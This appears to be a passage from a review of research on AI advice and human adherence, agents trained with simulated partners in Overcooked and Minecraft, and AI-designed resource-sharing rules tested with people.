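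Data from one plan may not show which plan is better. Suppose a developer has deployed plan B and finds that people err 25% of the time. If the error rate is fixed, plan A would yield an average of 7.5 points, and the developer should keep plan B. If people follow quantal response, the same data imply a λ of about 1.1. The model then predicts one error in 59,000 under plan A, which would yield an average of almost 10 points. A small trial of plan A would show which model is more accurate. In this example, the trial risks an average of only a quarter of a point per person, although some people would get nothing.

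De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, apply the stake-sensitive idea to advice. Their simulated user first picks an action a, then compares it with the suggested action a′ and switches with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\beta\,[\hat Q(a')-\hat Q(a)]\bigr)}$$

where β works like λ. The values in the brackets are what the user thinks each action is worth. This user usually accepts advice that looks much better than their own idea, but may reject good advice because they misunderstand the problem.

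Which assumption fits better probably depends on why people go wrong. Someone who weighs a suggestion will take more care when more is at stake, but someone who forgets or misreads it won't. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet let θ vary by situation and by recommended action, which can cover both kinds of person with enough data to estimate each value.

### Overrides in shops and warehouses

Companies have run large experiments on staff who can override a program's decisions. The results show that overrides can lose a lot of money, but that some are worth keeping.

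In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car parts retailer whose software flagged products for removal from stores. For each product, the retailer followed the software in some stores, chosen at random, and let its merchants decide in the others. The merchants overrode the software 71.24% of the time. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet think this suggests that merchants know more than the software when a product has little sales history. If so, the retailer would do better to let merchants decide about new products than to ban overrides.

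Zalando, an online fashion retailer, tested whether it could tell in advance which overrides of its pricing algorithm were good. The algorithm sets discounts, and managers can lower prices further. The managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm can't detect, but they apply the same discount in every country, while the algorithm adjusts to each market. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ranked the managers' changes by comparing the forecast profit margins at the managers' price and the algorithm's price.

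The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and only the worse half of the managers' changes. The company blocked these changes on a randomly chosen set of products for 15 days without telling the managers. Prices on those products were 30% higher than they would otherwise have been, revenue was 60% lower, and profit was 237% higher. The percentage increase in profit is probably so large because these products had been making very little profit.

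The second experiment blocked all price changes for a random part of an assortment of 650,000 products in eight countries. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38% and profit didn't change significantly overall. Blocking the half of the changes with better forecasts reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to increase it, although this time the increase was not statistically significant.

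So the company could use a forecast it already had to keep many of the useful overrides and block many of the harmful ones. Two weeks is a short test for a fashion retailer, though. Products that don't sell at the higher price may need a larger discount later, and a two-week profit figure wouldn't necessarily include that loss. Three of the study's four authors worked for Zalando.

Both retailers tested what happens without overrides, whereas Alibaba changed the advice. Its software tells warehouse workers which box to use for each order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2021), Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some workers fitted orders into smaller boxes because they knew that many items fold or compress, which the software ignored. Others switched to larger boxes, perhaps because careful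 packing takes more effort.

Sun and colleagues predicted which packing instructions workers were likely to reject and changed the recommended box size for those orders. In a randomised trial, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the researchers report that average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

A single fixed adherence level θ can't explain this success, because each package is close to a one-off decision, and the best advice for such decisions doesn't depend on θ. Changing the advice probably helped because workers rejected some instructions more often than others, and because switching boxes itself takes time. The model can represent the uneven rejections by letting adherence depend on the recommendation. But it leaves out the time lost in switching, because it gives a rejected recommendation the same result as no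 recommendation.

Adherence-aware planning has more difficulty with cases in which staff knew better than the advice. If the advice is optimal according to the planner's model, no override can improve on it within that model. The planner therefore can't use the model to distinguish a merchant who keeps a promising new product in stores from one who clings to an old one. The same problem arose with patrol officers who overrode a schedule. Planning around overrides makes sense only after someone has checked, as the two retailers did, whether the overrides do harm.

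### Learning about the user during the task

An assistant that meets a new user doesn't know their adherence level or habits. Dieckow and Murena built one that estimates both as it goes. It starts with a range of possible users, each with a probability. Before each suggestion, it draws several of them at random, works out the best advice for each, and picks a suggestion from the results. It then updates the probabilities using the chance that each possible user would have taken the action it observed:

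$$P(\text{action}) = \alpha\,\mathbf 1[\text{action}=\text{suggestion}] + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{habit}}(\text{action})$$

Suppose a user follows either 20% or 80% of suggestions and otherwise picks between two actions at random. The first kind of user takes the suggested action 60% of the time, and the second kind 90%. Seeing the user take the other action once therefore multiplies the odds that they are the first kind by four, while seeing them take the suggested action once multiplies the odds that they are the second kind by only 1.5. If the user would have taken the suggested action anyway, taking it is no evidence of whether they listen.

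In a grid with areas that strongly repelled the user, this assistant did significantly better than one that always suggested the best action when the user accepted at most 30% of suggestions. It did about as well as an assistant that knew the user from the start. With a user who moved at random, it did about as well as ordinary advice. In a last test, where acceptance declined exponentially over time and the assistant could choose to say nothing, it learned to save its suggestions for the moments that mattered most. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) also lets the machine withhold advice, and presents algorithms that learn when to do so. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) show in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* that withholding recommendations can also reduce over-reliance among people who are reluctant to contradict them.

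All of this assumes that the assistant knows the user's goal. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant instead infers the goal, along with the user's biases. When choosing advice, it also considers what the user's reaction will reveal. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock, it did better than an assistant that ignored the user's biases, and better than programs that first learned the user's goal and then made the decisions themselves. Letting the assistant act as well as advise improved results further, but the user could then no longer reject every bad decision.

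Two users can make the same mistakes for different reasons and need different help. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), Zhu, Katt and Kaski model users who reason well but forget. A simulated user looks at an object in one room of a maze and must then walk to the matching object at one of two exits. At every step, the user may forget the object. Users with moderate memory loss look at the object for longer before leaving. Users with worse memory turn back to check, which would look irrational to someone who assumed that they remembered it. Users with no memory guess without looking.

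The assistant estimates how quickly the user forgets by watching their moves. It simulates what a user would remember at each of several candidate rates of forgetting, and gives more weight to the rates that predict the observed moves. After 45 steps, the average error of its estimate had fallen by 90%. It can then stay silent, remind the user of what they saw for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one. It mostly left users with good memories alone, and gave moderately forgetful users reminders and some direct advice. Reminders were useless to users who forgot almost at once, so the assistant told them which way to go.

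These studies tested the assistants only on simulated users. Except for Dieckow and Murena's random user, the researchers generated these users from much the same models that the assistants used to understand them. With real people, an assistant may not be able to separate goals from biases. De Peuter and Kaski cite earlier work showing that a person's behaviour doesn't always contain enough information to identify both. For example, someone who keeps rejecting the shortest route may be misjudging distances or may prefer the view along another route.

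### Competing with a personal AI

People increasingly check professional advice with a chatbot, and may follow the chatbot's recommendation instead. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an institution that competes with such an assistant. The institution doesn't know whether a person will consult the AI, but it can predict the AI's advice by asking it the same question.

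Suppose an employer wants a buyer to order 100 units. The buyer's own guess is also 100, but a popular AI assistant would recommend 80. The buyer orders the average of the numbers they have. If the employer recommends 100, a buyer who doesn't consult the AI orders 100 and one who does orders about 93.

In the model, the employer does better by exaggerating. If half the buyers consult the AI, the recommendation that minimises the average squared error is about 106. Buyers who don't consult the AI then order 103, and those who do order about 95. If everyone consults it, the employer recommends 120 and every buyer orders 100.

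The employer's loss is zero when nobody consults the AI and when everybody does. It is highest in between, at a consultation rate of 60% in this example, because a single recommendation has to serve both groups. The exaggeration also leads people who never asked the AI to place worse orders than they would have with honest advice.

Liu and Sinchaisri also consider institutions that, for legal or ethical reasons, can't distort their advice but can pay to become more trusted, for example by obtaining a certificate or adding explanations. Greater use of personal AI makes this investment less worthwhile if the AI already brings people close enough to the institution's target, and more worthwhile otherwise.

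The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that people keep trusting the institution however much it exaggerates. A buyer who compared recommendations with actual sales would eventually notice that the employer's numbers were too high and discount them. The employer would then have to exaggerate more. The target may also serve the institution rather than the person. If 80 units was the right order, counteracting the AI steers buyers away from the better advice.

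## Game-playing agents trained with simulated partners

Most assistants that learn about their users have been tested only with simulated users. Agents that play the cooking game Overcooked are an exception, since researchers have tested them with hundreds of people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the game in which two chefs share a kitchen and a score. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it for 20 points. As in any common-payoff game, a person's mistake lowers the agent's score as much as their own.

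### Practising with a copy

Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself and adjusts its policy to score more. This works well in competitive games such as Go, where a human opponent who plays worse than the copy is easier to beat. When the players share a score, self-play teaches the agent to rely on a partner with the same skill and habits.

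Suppose two chefs carry food around a central counter. They score 10 if they go round in the same direction and 0 if they collide. An agent could instead wait to see which way its partner goes and then follow, which scores 9. In self-play, both copies of the agent soon settle on one direction, say clockwise, because it scores 10 every time, and training gives them no incentive to wait. With a new human partner who picks a direction at random, the clockwise agent averages 5, while an agent that waits would score 9.

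Once the developers freeze the policy, the agent is committed to always going clockwise. This would be the best possible commitment if the person knew about it and responded optimally, because they would go clockwise too. But a person who has just met the agent doesn't know which way it will go, and the agent can't help them because it never learned to give way before its policy was frozen.

People can learn from the collisions, however. In one of the kitchens in Carroll's study, the self-play agents always carried soup to the right and then down, even when a person was blocking the corner. Players learned to keep clear of the corner, so they did all the adapting.

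### Five kitchens and sixty people

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, which most later studies have reused.

| Kitchen | What the players have to coordinate |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving in a small space without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work, since each player is closer to different things |
| Coordination Ring | Going round in the same direction |
| Forced Coordination | Passing items across, since neither player can serve a soup alone |
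| Counter Circuit | Handing onions over a counter, which is faster than carrying them round it |

To build a human model, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing together and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, after dropping the very poor ones. They trained a neural network to predict a player's next action from the current situation, a method called behaviour cloning. They used half of the games to build a model for training agents, and the other half to build a separate "human proxy" for testing them. Most of these models played about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but they were much weaker in the last two.

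The main comparison was between an agent trained by self-play, one from a group of three agents trained together, and one trained with the human model. The first two scored very well with partners like themselves, but when paired with the human proxy, they struggled to match even the human model playing in the agent's role. The agent trained with the human model did considerably better with the proxy, though not as well as one trained with the proxy itself.

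A planning program did no better when it assumed a perfect partner, partly because it predicted that the other chef would move faster than people do. Giving the planner a human model helped only if the model was exactly right. With the model built from the other half of the data, the two chefs often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

The self-play agent's failure is clearest in Asymmetric Advantages, which has two pots. The agent had learned to use only the top one. When the soup there was ready, the agent waited for its partner to deliver it, while the person had decided to start filling the bottom pot. The agent trained with the human model used both pots.

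Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 online players and paired each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model did best in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because real people adapted to the self-play agents and the proxy couldn't.

The lead over self-play also depends on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 games that were incomplete or in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the difference from self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Real users also test the limits of their assistants, so the results that include those games may be the better guide.

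The experiment did not establish why the human model helped. It may have taught the agent how people play, or its clumsiness may have exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out. If that explanation is right, developers don't need human data.

### Varied partners without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested that possibility with a method called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point so that they would develop different ways of playing. They saved three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then trained with all 96 saved versions, which no longer learned, so it had to adapt to them.

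Including less skilled partners in training was essential. The FCP agent and a human proxy delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Increasing the training population from four agents to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 soups to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

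In a study with 114 people, those paired with the FCP agent delivered more soups than those paired with any other agent, including one trained with an imitation-based human model. People also preferred the FCP agent, though their preference for it over the imitation-trained agent was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The FCP agent divided its work between two pots slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot, as Carroll's had. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the imitation-trained agent, because Strouse and colleagues had a third less human data per kitchen than Carroll and colleagues.

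FCP avoids the expense and privacy problems of recording people, and its simulated partners vary widely in skill. However, they all try to maximise the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An FCP agent ignored the player's moves and added onions, which made the soup worthless. An agent trained only with score-maximisers can treat a person's preference as a mistake. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners when the reward doesn't match how people approach a task.

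### The case for human data

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches with 80 online players in Counter Circuit and a harder version of it. In the harder version, players can make either onion or tomato soup, and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. There, an agent trained with a single imitation model beat FCP and two other population methods, reversing the earlier result.

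One of those methods deliberately creates partners with incompatible habits. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), it was the only method whose agents scored higher with 25 users in Coordination Ring than an expert human partner did with the same users. But in Liang's harder kitchen, it never produced a partner that made tomato soup, which people make all the time. A population with many different habits can therefore still lack a common human one.

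Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, combines games played by artificial partners with games played by people. It compresses each recorded game into a few numbers that describe a player's style, then generates new partners whose styles fall between the recorded ones. Trained on one artificial population, GAMMA raised the score with people in the harder kitchen from 64 to 88. The best version started with artificial partners, then used a few dozen human games to make the generated partners more like people. It beat the strongest earlier method by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in the harder kitchen.

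When GAMMA was trained on human games alone, it outperformed the simple imitation model in only one of the two kitchens. This suggests that a small set of recordings is more useful for choosing among artificial partners than for building a human model from scratch.

### Small changes to the kitchen

Training with a varied population of partners doesn't protect an agent from changes in its surroundings. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette et al. (2025) swapped two tiles in each of the five kitchens. Their FCP agents had averaged 133 points with three kinds of unfamiliar partner in the original kitchens, but averaged 9 in the altered ones, even though each agent now played with a copy of itself, which is usually the easiest partner.

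In their alternative, one part of the agent chooses the next task, such as fetching a dish, and the other works out the moves. Trained with the same partners, this agent averaged 127 in the altered kitchens. In the original kitchens, people scored higher with it than with ordinary FCP and found it easier to understand.

Carroll and colleagues had suggested another remedy in 2019: training one agent on many different kitchens so that self-play would have to produce more general habits. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) did this with a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. Although the agent had only played with itself, it cooperated better with people than population-trained agents did. This supports the idea that human data had partly been making up for a narrow range of training layouts.

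Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens in training. They first tested the idea in a simpler game, where two players score when both stand on the same one of two goals. With new partners and new goal positions, an agent trained by self-play in many settings scored about half as much as their agent. Self-play had produced arbitrary habits despite the varied settings.

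Their agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In a study with 73 people in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it scored significantly higher than five other methods and received better ratings for adapting to the player. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the five other methods had trained in both.

The new agent's policy is frozen, like the other agents', but its actions depend on how its partner has played so far. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it puts an onion in the nearest pot if its partner seems skilled. With a weaker partner, it tends to use the other pot, where its onion is the last one needed to start a soup. An agent committed to a rule like this is easier for a person to play with than one committed to "always clockwise".

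More variety among partners doesn't always produce a better agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of four training populations acted in the same situations. In both kitchens tested with people, their population was the least varied of the four, yet it produced the best agent. The varied kitchens or the prediction task may have mattered more than the variety of partners, or the measure may count differences that people don't care about.

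### Scores that did not carry over to people

Researchers usually choose agents by testing them with simulated partners, because studies with people are slow and expensive. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues collected published scores and rescaled them to games of 400 steps. A method called FCP averaged 157 points with a human proxy but 119 with people. Another method, PECAN, averaged 105 with a proxy and 134 with people. Choosing between the two by their scores with proxies would therefore have favored FCP, which did worse with people.

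The comparison is rough because the numbers come from different studies. FCP's games with people were shorter than its games with the proxy, so a larger share of each game passed before the first soup. This probably explains part of its drop, but is unlikely to explain a loss of a quarter of the score.

Liang and colleagues point out that an agent trained with an imitation model can learn to exploit that model's errors, and will then score well with any proxy that has the same errors. They therefore judged such agents only by their results with people. Imitation models also usually learn from people playing with each other, so they may not predict how someone reacts to an unfamiliar agent, just as models of poachers can fail when patrols change.

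Agents can fail when a partner departs from recorded play in even simple ways. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), Carroll's published agents, including the one trained with a human model, stopped making progress when a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down.

Scores with human partners can also miss an agent's weaknesses, because a person can do more of the work to make up for a poor partner. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people paired with an AI took over more and more of the dish deliveries, but the team's score did not visibly change.

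People's ratings of an agent capture some of what its score misses. Strouse and colleagues found that people preferred the imitation-trained agent to one from a population that had trained together, although the two delivered similar numbers of soups. In Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' study, imitation-trained agents got better ratings than FCP agents despite generally lower scores. The ratings came from two different groups of people, but together the studies suggest that people find an agent easier to work with if it has trained with something like a person.

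### Helping someone build a house

The agent in Overcooked knows what the team is trying to achieve, but the assistant in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does not. It helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. The assistant has to infer the plan, out of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, from what the person builds. This is an "assistance game", in which both players share a reward that depends on a goal only the person knows. Here the reward is one point for each correct block, minus one for each wrong block.

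Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that work, produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to stop placing them. AssistanceZero separates predicting from choosing actions. One part of its neural network estimates which block belongs in each position, and another predicts the person's next action. The program uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess.

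The assistant also needs a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight and compared them with recordings of five real people. The table shows four of the simulated people. A lower prediction error means a better match to the real people's actions.

| Simulated person | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, with some noise | 12.23 | 99% |
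| Maximises reward by planning ahead | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates recorded players and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisy maximiser, which is close to a step-by-step version of quantal response, predicted people's actions worst. It also built much faster than people did, so the problem may partly be that it had too little noise. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors added up and it built too slowly. Adding some planning to imitation produced a simulated person who acted and progressed like a real one.

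Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated people and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with reward-maximisers did worst, and those trained with simulated people that combined imitation and planning did best. With the simulated person chosen for the final version, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179.

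Sixteen people then tried the final version. Each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and they did the other four in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to predict human players and then to copy an expert helper. They didn't know which helper they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the copying assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

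This is encouraging for such a difficult task, but the study was small, and the copying assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help. People tried only one version of AssistanceZero, so the evidence that a realistic human model produces a better assistant still comes from simulation.

### Language models as simulated people

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with a language model playing the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) sets up such a conversation, where the assistant doesn't know what the user wants and can ask questions. The assistant's model of the user is deliberately made different from the simulated user. This makes the test harder than it would be if the model were accurate, though it still involves no real user.

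*MIMESIS* (2026) observes that when models trained as helpful assistants simulate users, those users are more cooperative, explicit and alike than real ones. Like a self-play agent, an assistant that trains with them learns to expect an unrealistic partner, in this case one who states every need clearly.

*MIMESIS* proposes a user simulator trained on human conversations, with 13 patterns of behaviour drawn from real users. Across eight environments, assistants trained with this simulator did better than assistants trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They also did better with all nine simulated users that neither group had trained with. The history of Overcooked agents is a reason to wait for results with people, and to be equally cautious about tests of medical chatbots on simulated patients.

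Simulated people can also respond to repeated contact differently from real people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared small open-source models with people in a game where each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. People cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed every round. Most of the models either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed. A developer who used these models to predict how people come to trust a fixed policy could wrongly conclude that repeated contact reduces trust.

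## Rules for sharing resources designed by AI

An AI can also lead a whole group by following a fixed rule for what each member receives. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AI systems to divide money among players in online games. They froze each rule before testing it, and in the first experiments people had to learn the rule from its effects. Like some of the Overcooked agents, the AI systems trained with simulated players that imitated recorded human play.

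### An investment game with unequal players

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play ten-round games in groups of four. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Players chose how many coins to put in a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60% and was divided among the players according to a rule.

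Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of their 10 coins and each poorer player puts in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The table shows how each of three standard rules would divide the fund, and how people voted between that rule and the AI's after trying both.

| Rule | Shares depend on | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
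| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, all are equal | 6.8 | 6.8 | 513 of 776 (66%) |
| Libertarian | Coins put in | 8.0 | 6.4 | 450 of 740 (61%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins put in | 3.9 | 7.8 | 951 of 1,744 (55%) |

Each of the three rules has a weakness. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin put in, so contributions fell during the game. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for each coin, which encourages everyone to contribute but keeps the richer player far ahead. The liberal egalitarian rule helps the poorer players, but the richer player in the example ends the round with 8.9 coins, less than the 10 they would have had by contributing nothing. In a first experiment with 756 people, richer players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer.

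### Learning to win votes

Training the AI took far more games than real players could provide, so Koster and colleagues built virtual players. According to an earlier preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), they used data from 4,809 ten-round games. Each virtual player was a neural network with a memory that predicted one person's next contribution from everyone's coins, contributions and payouts.

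The virtual players also voted. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to the coins they had received. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are a player's total relative payouts under rules A and B, the virtual player votes for A with probability

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-1.4\,(r_A-r_B)\bigr)}$$

This has the same form as quantal response with two options. The AI played simulated games and adjusted its rule to win more votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among standard rules.

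The resulting rule also rewards people mainly for the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

### How people voted

New participants played ten rounds under each of two rules, in varying order, and then voted for one. Each rule's chance of being used in a final paid game equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically. The AI's rule won significantly more votes, in the statistical sense, than each of the three standard rules.

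The AI-designed rule's share of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how unequal the players were. It won 64.5% when everyone had 10 coins, but 47.4% when the poorer players had only 2, which is not significantly different from an even split. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted that the liberal egalitarian rule would be the strongest rival, and that it would be hardest to beat in the most unequal games.

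The result for equal players is surprising because the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are the same in that case, and a perfectly rational player would already contribute everything. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, suggests that the AI's larger rewards for contributing helped people learn faster. Similarly, a leader facing a quantal follower does better by making the right choice clearly more attractive than the wrong one.

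Koster and colleagues also tested the AI against human referees. They trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The 244 players gave the AI's rule 62.4% of their votes. The human referees responded less than the AI to what people contributed, and gave too little to poorer players who contributed generously. The AI was trained on far more games, so the comparison doesn't show what experienced human referees could do.

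### Rules designed for selfish players

To find out whether the AI needed human data, Koster and colleagues trained a second rule with simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. These players knew the rule exactly and adjusted their contributions step by step to earn more. They voted by the same formula as the other virtual players, so they differed only in how they contributed.

Of 736 new participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained with imitated people. When players started with unequal amounts, the rule designed for selfish players paid out mostly to the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. Among real people, the richer players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. The simulated richer players may have kept contributing for a very small gain, or may have adjusted more slowly than real people. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two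 rules did about equally well.

A rule trained with selfish players can still work if it has a different goal. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) used such players to train a rule to maximise the group's total earnings. With 236 groups of real people, it produced higher earnings than four simpler rules, including equal and proportional shares. But many participants dropped out, and the researchers discarded 39% of the responses because a program had made them at random.

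The different goals probably explain much of the difference in results. Total earnings depend only on how much people contribute, so an AI trying to increase them could concentrate on rewarding contributions. An AI that needed votes had a reason to take as much from the richer player as its simulations suggested it could.

### A shared pool that can collapse

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which bad decisions have lasting effects. A pool starts with 200 units, its maximum. In each round, the AI hands out units to four players, who decide how many to keep and how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%. If the pool runs out, the game ends.

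If the AI hands out all 200 units, the players have to return 143 to refill the pool, since 143 × 1.4 is about 200. That lets them keep 57 units between them, or about 14 each, in every round. A player who keeps more than that benefits at the expense of the group.

Two simple rules failed in opposite ways. When the players received equal amounts regardless of how much they had returned, many kept too much, and only 5% of groups still had all four players active after 40 rounds. Under a proportional rule, each player's next allocation depended on their share of the returns. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing, so they could never return anything again. The pool survived in 60% of these games, but never with all four players active.

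The researchers trained virtual players on 537 games, then trained an AI to maximise the total those players kept. This time the AI could remember earlier rounds. They tested it with 40 new groups and tested three simpler rules with 40 groups each.

The AI's groups kept about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, which was the best of the three by this measure, and they divided what they kept more equally. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was just over 0.2 for the AI and just under 0.4 for the proportional rule. The pool survived in 65% of the AI's games, and more than half of those still had all four players.

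The AI shared more equally when the pool was large and favoured reliable contributors when it was small. It typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. This gave them a chance to contribute again, which the proportional rule never did.

### The simpler rule

Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a formula. If the pool holds R units and player i made a fraction $f_i$ of the last round's returns, the player receives

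$$w\,\frac{R}{4}+(1-w)\,R f_i,\qquad w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

The first part is an equal share and the second is proportional. The virtual players kept the most when the exponent was 22, which makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows what happens if three players returned equal amounts in the last round and the fourth returned nothing.

| Units in the pool | Weight on equal shares (w) | Player who returned nothing gets | Each other player gets |
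|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 194 | 51% | 25 | 56 |
| 180 | 10% | 4 | 59 |
| 160 | 0.7% | 0.3 | 53 |

Players could return only whole units, so someone who received 0.3 units was still shut out. Excluded players could rejoin only when the others had nearly refilled the pool, and the amount they were offered was then large enough to matter.

In a test with 40 groups for each rule, players earned more under the formula and the AI than under the proportional rule, with no significant difference between the formula and the AI. The formula divided the earnings more equally than the other two rules did.

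The researchers then trained a new AI on a larger set of games and compared it with the formula, using 80 groups for each. Players kept more under the new AI, but the amounts they kept were less equal. They rated the formula fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play with it again. But players under the formula had read an explanation of how it worked, while those under the AI had read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The explanation may account for some of the formula's popularity.

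In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) extended the idea to networks of overlapping pools. Their AI raised cooperation to nearly 100%, compared with about 50% under proportional sharing and almost none under equal sharing. They also extracted simpler rules from it, including one that gives poorly connected players some protection from running out, rewards moderately connected players for contributing, and limits how much the best connected accumulate. All the players were simulated and changed their strategies by a fixed formula, so the study can't show how people would respond.

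### Keeping the virtual players accurate

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox in this approach. Designing a good rule requires a good model of how people behave under it, but nobody can observe that behaviour until the rule exists. Patrol planners had the same problem when they changed their patrols.

Both of Koster's teams began by collecting data under many rules, including some from early versions of the AI. In the voting study, they also checked the virtual players against 384 new people in conditions close to the final test. In the common-pool study, they added each experiment's results to the training data, which grew from 537 games to 990, and trained new virtual players before building the second AI.

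It isn't clear how much the retraining helped. Only the second AI earned players significantly more than the formula did, but its test had twice as many groups for each rule, which made a small difference easier to detect. The researchers didn't test the two AIs against each other with people.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, built their method around retraining. They began with a random rule in the investment game and ran seven cycles with 1,656 people in total. In each cycle, new people played under the latest rule, the researchers retrained the virtual players on all the data so far, and the AI improved its rule. The researchers kept the training short in all but the last cycle so that the rule wouldn't move too far from what people had experienced.

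Older versions of the virtual players predicted later groups less well. The second version's error in predicting the fourth group's contributions was about 23% higher than the fourth version's, and the third version's was about 14% higher. The researchers conclude that people's behaviour had changed with the rule. But the fourth version had also trained on some of that group's data and used a larger network, so not all of the gap reflects a change in behaviour. The final rule won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, close to the original AI's 54.5%, and used about a quarter as many training games. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

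In the common-pool experiments, Koster and colleagues plotted earnings, inequality, the number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out, and found that the results from virtual and real players overlapped closely. Simulations with the virtual players also correctly predicted that the formula would do about as well as the first AI, although these players had never trained on games that used the formula.

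This is better evidence than there was for the poaching models, but the formula was not entirely new to the virtual players. In each round, it makes a mixture of equal and proportional offers, and the training games had included many such mixtures. Only the way the mixture changed with the size of the pool was new. A rule that let players punish one another, for example, would have been a harder test.

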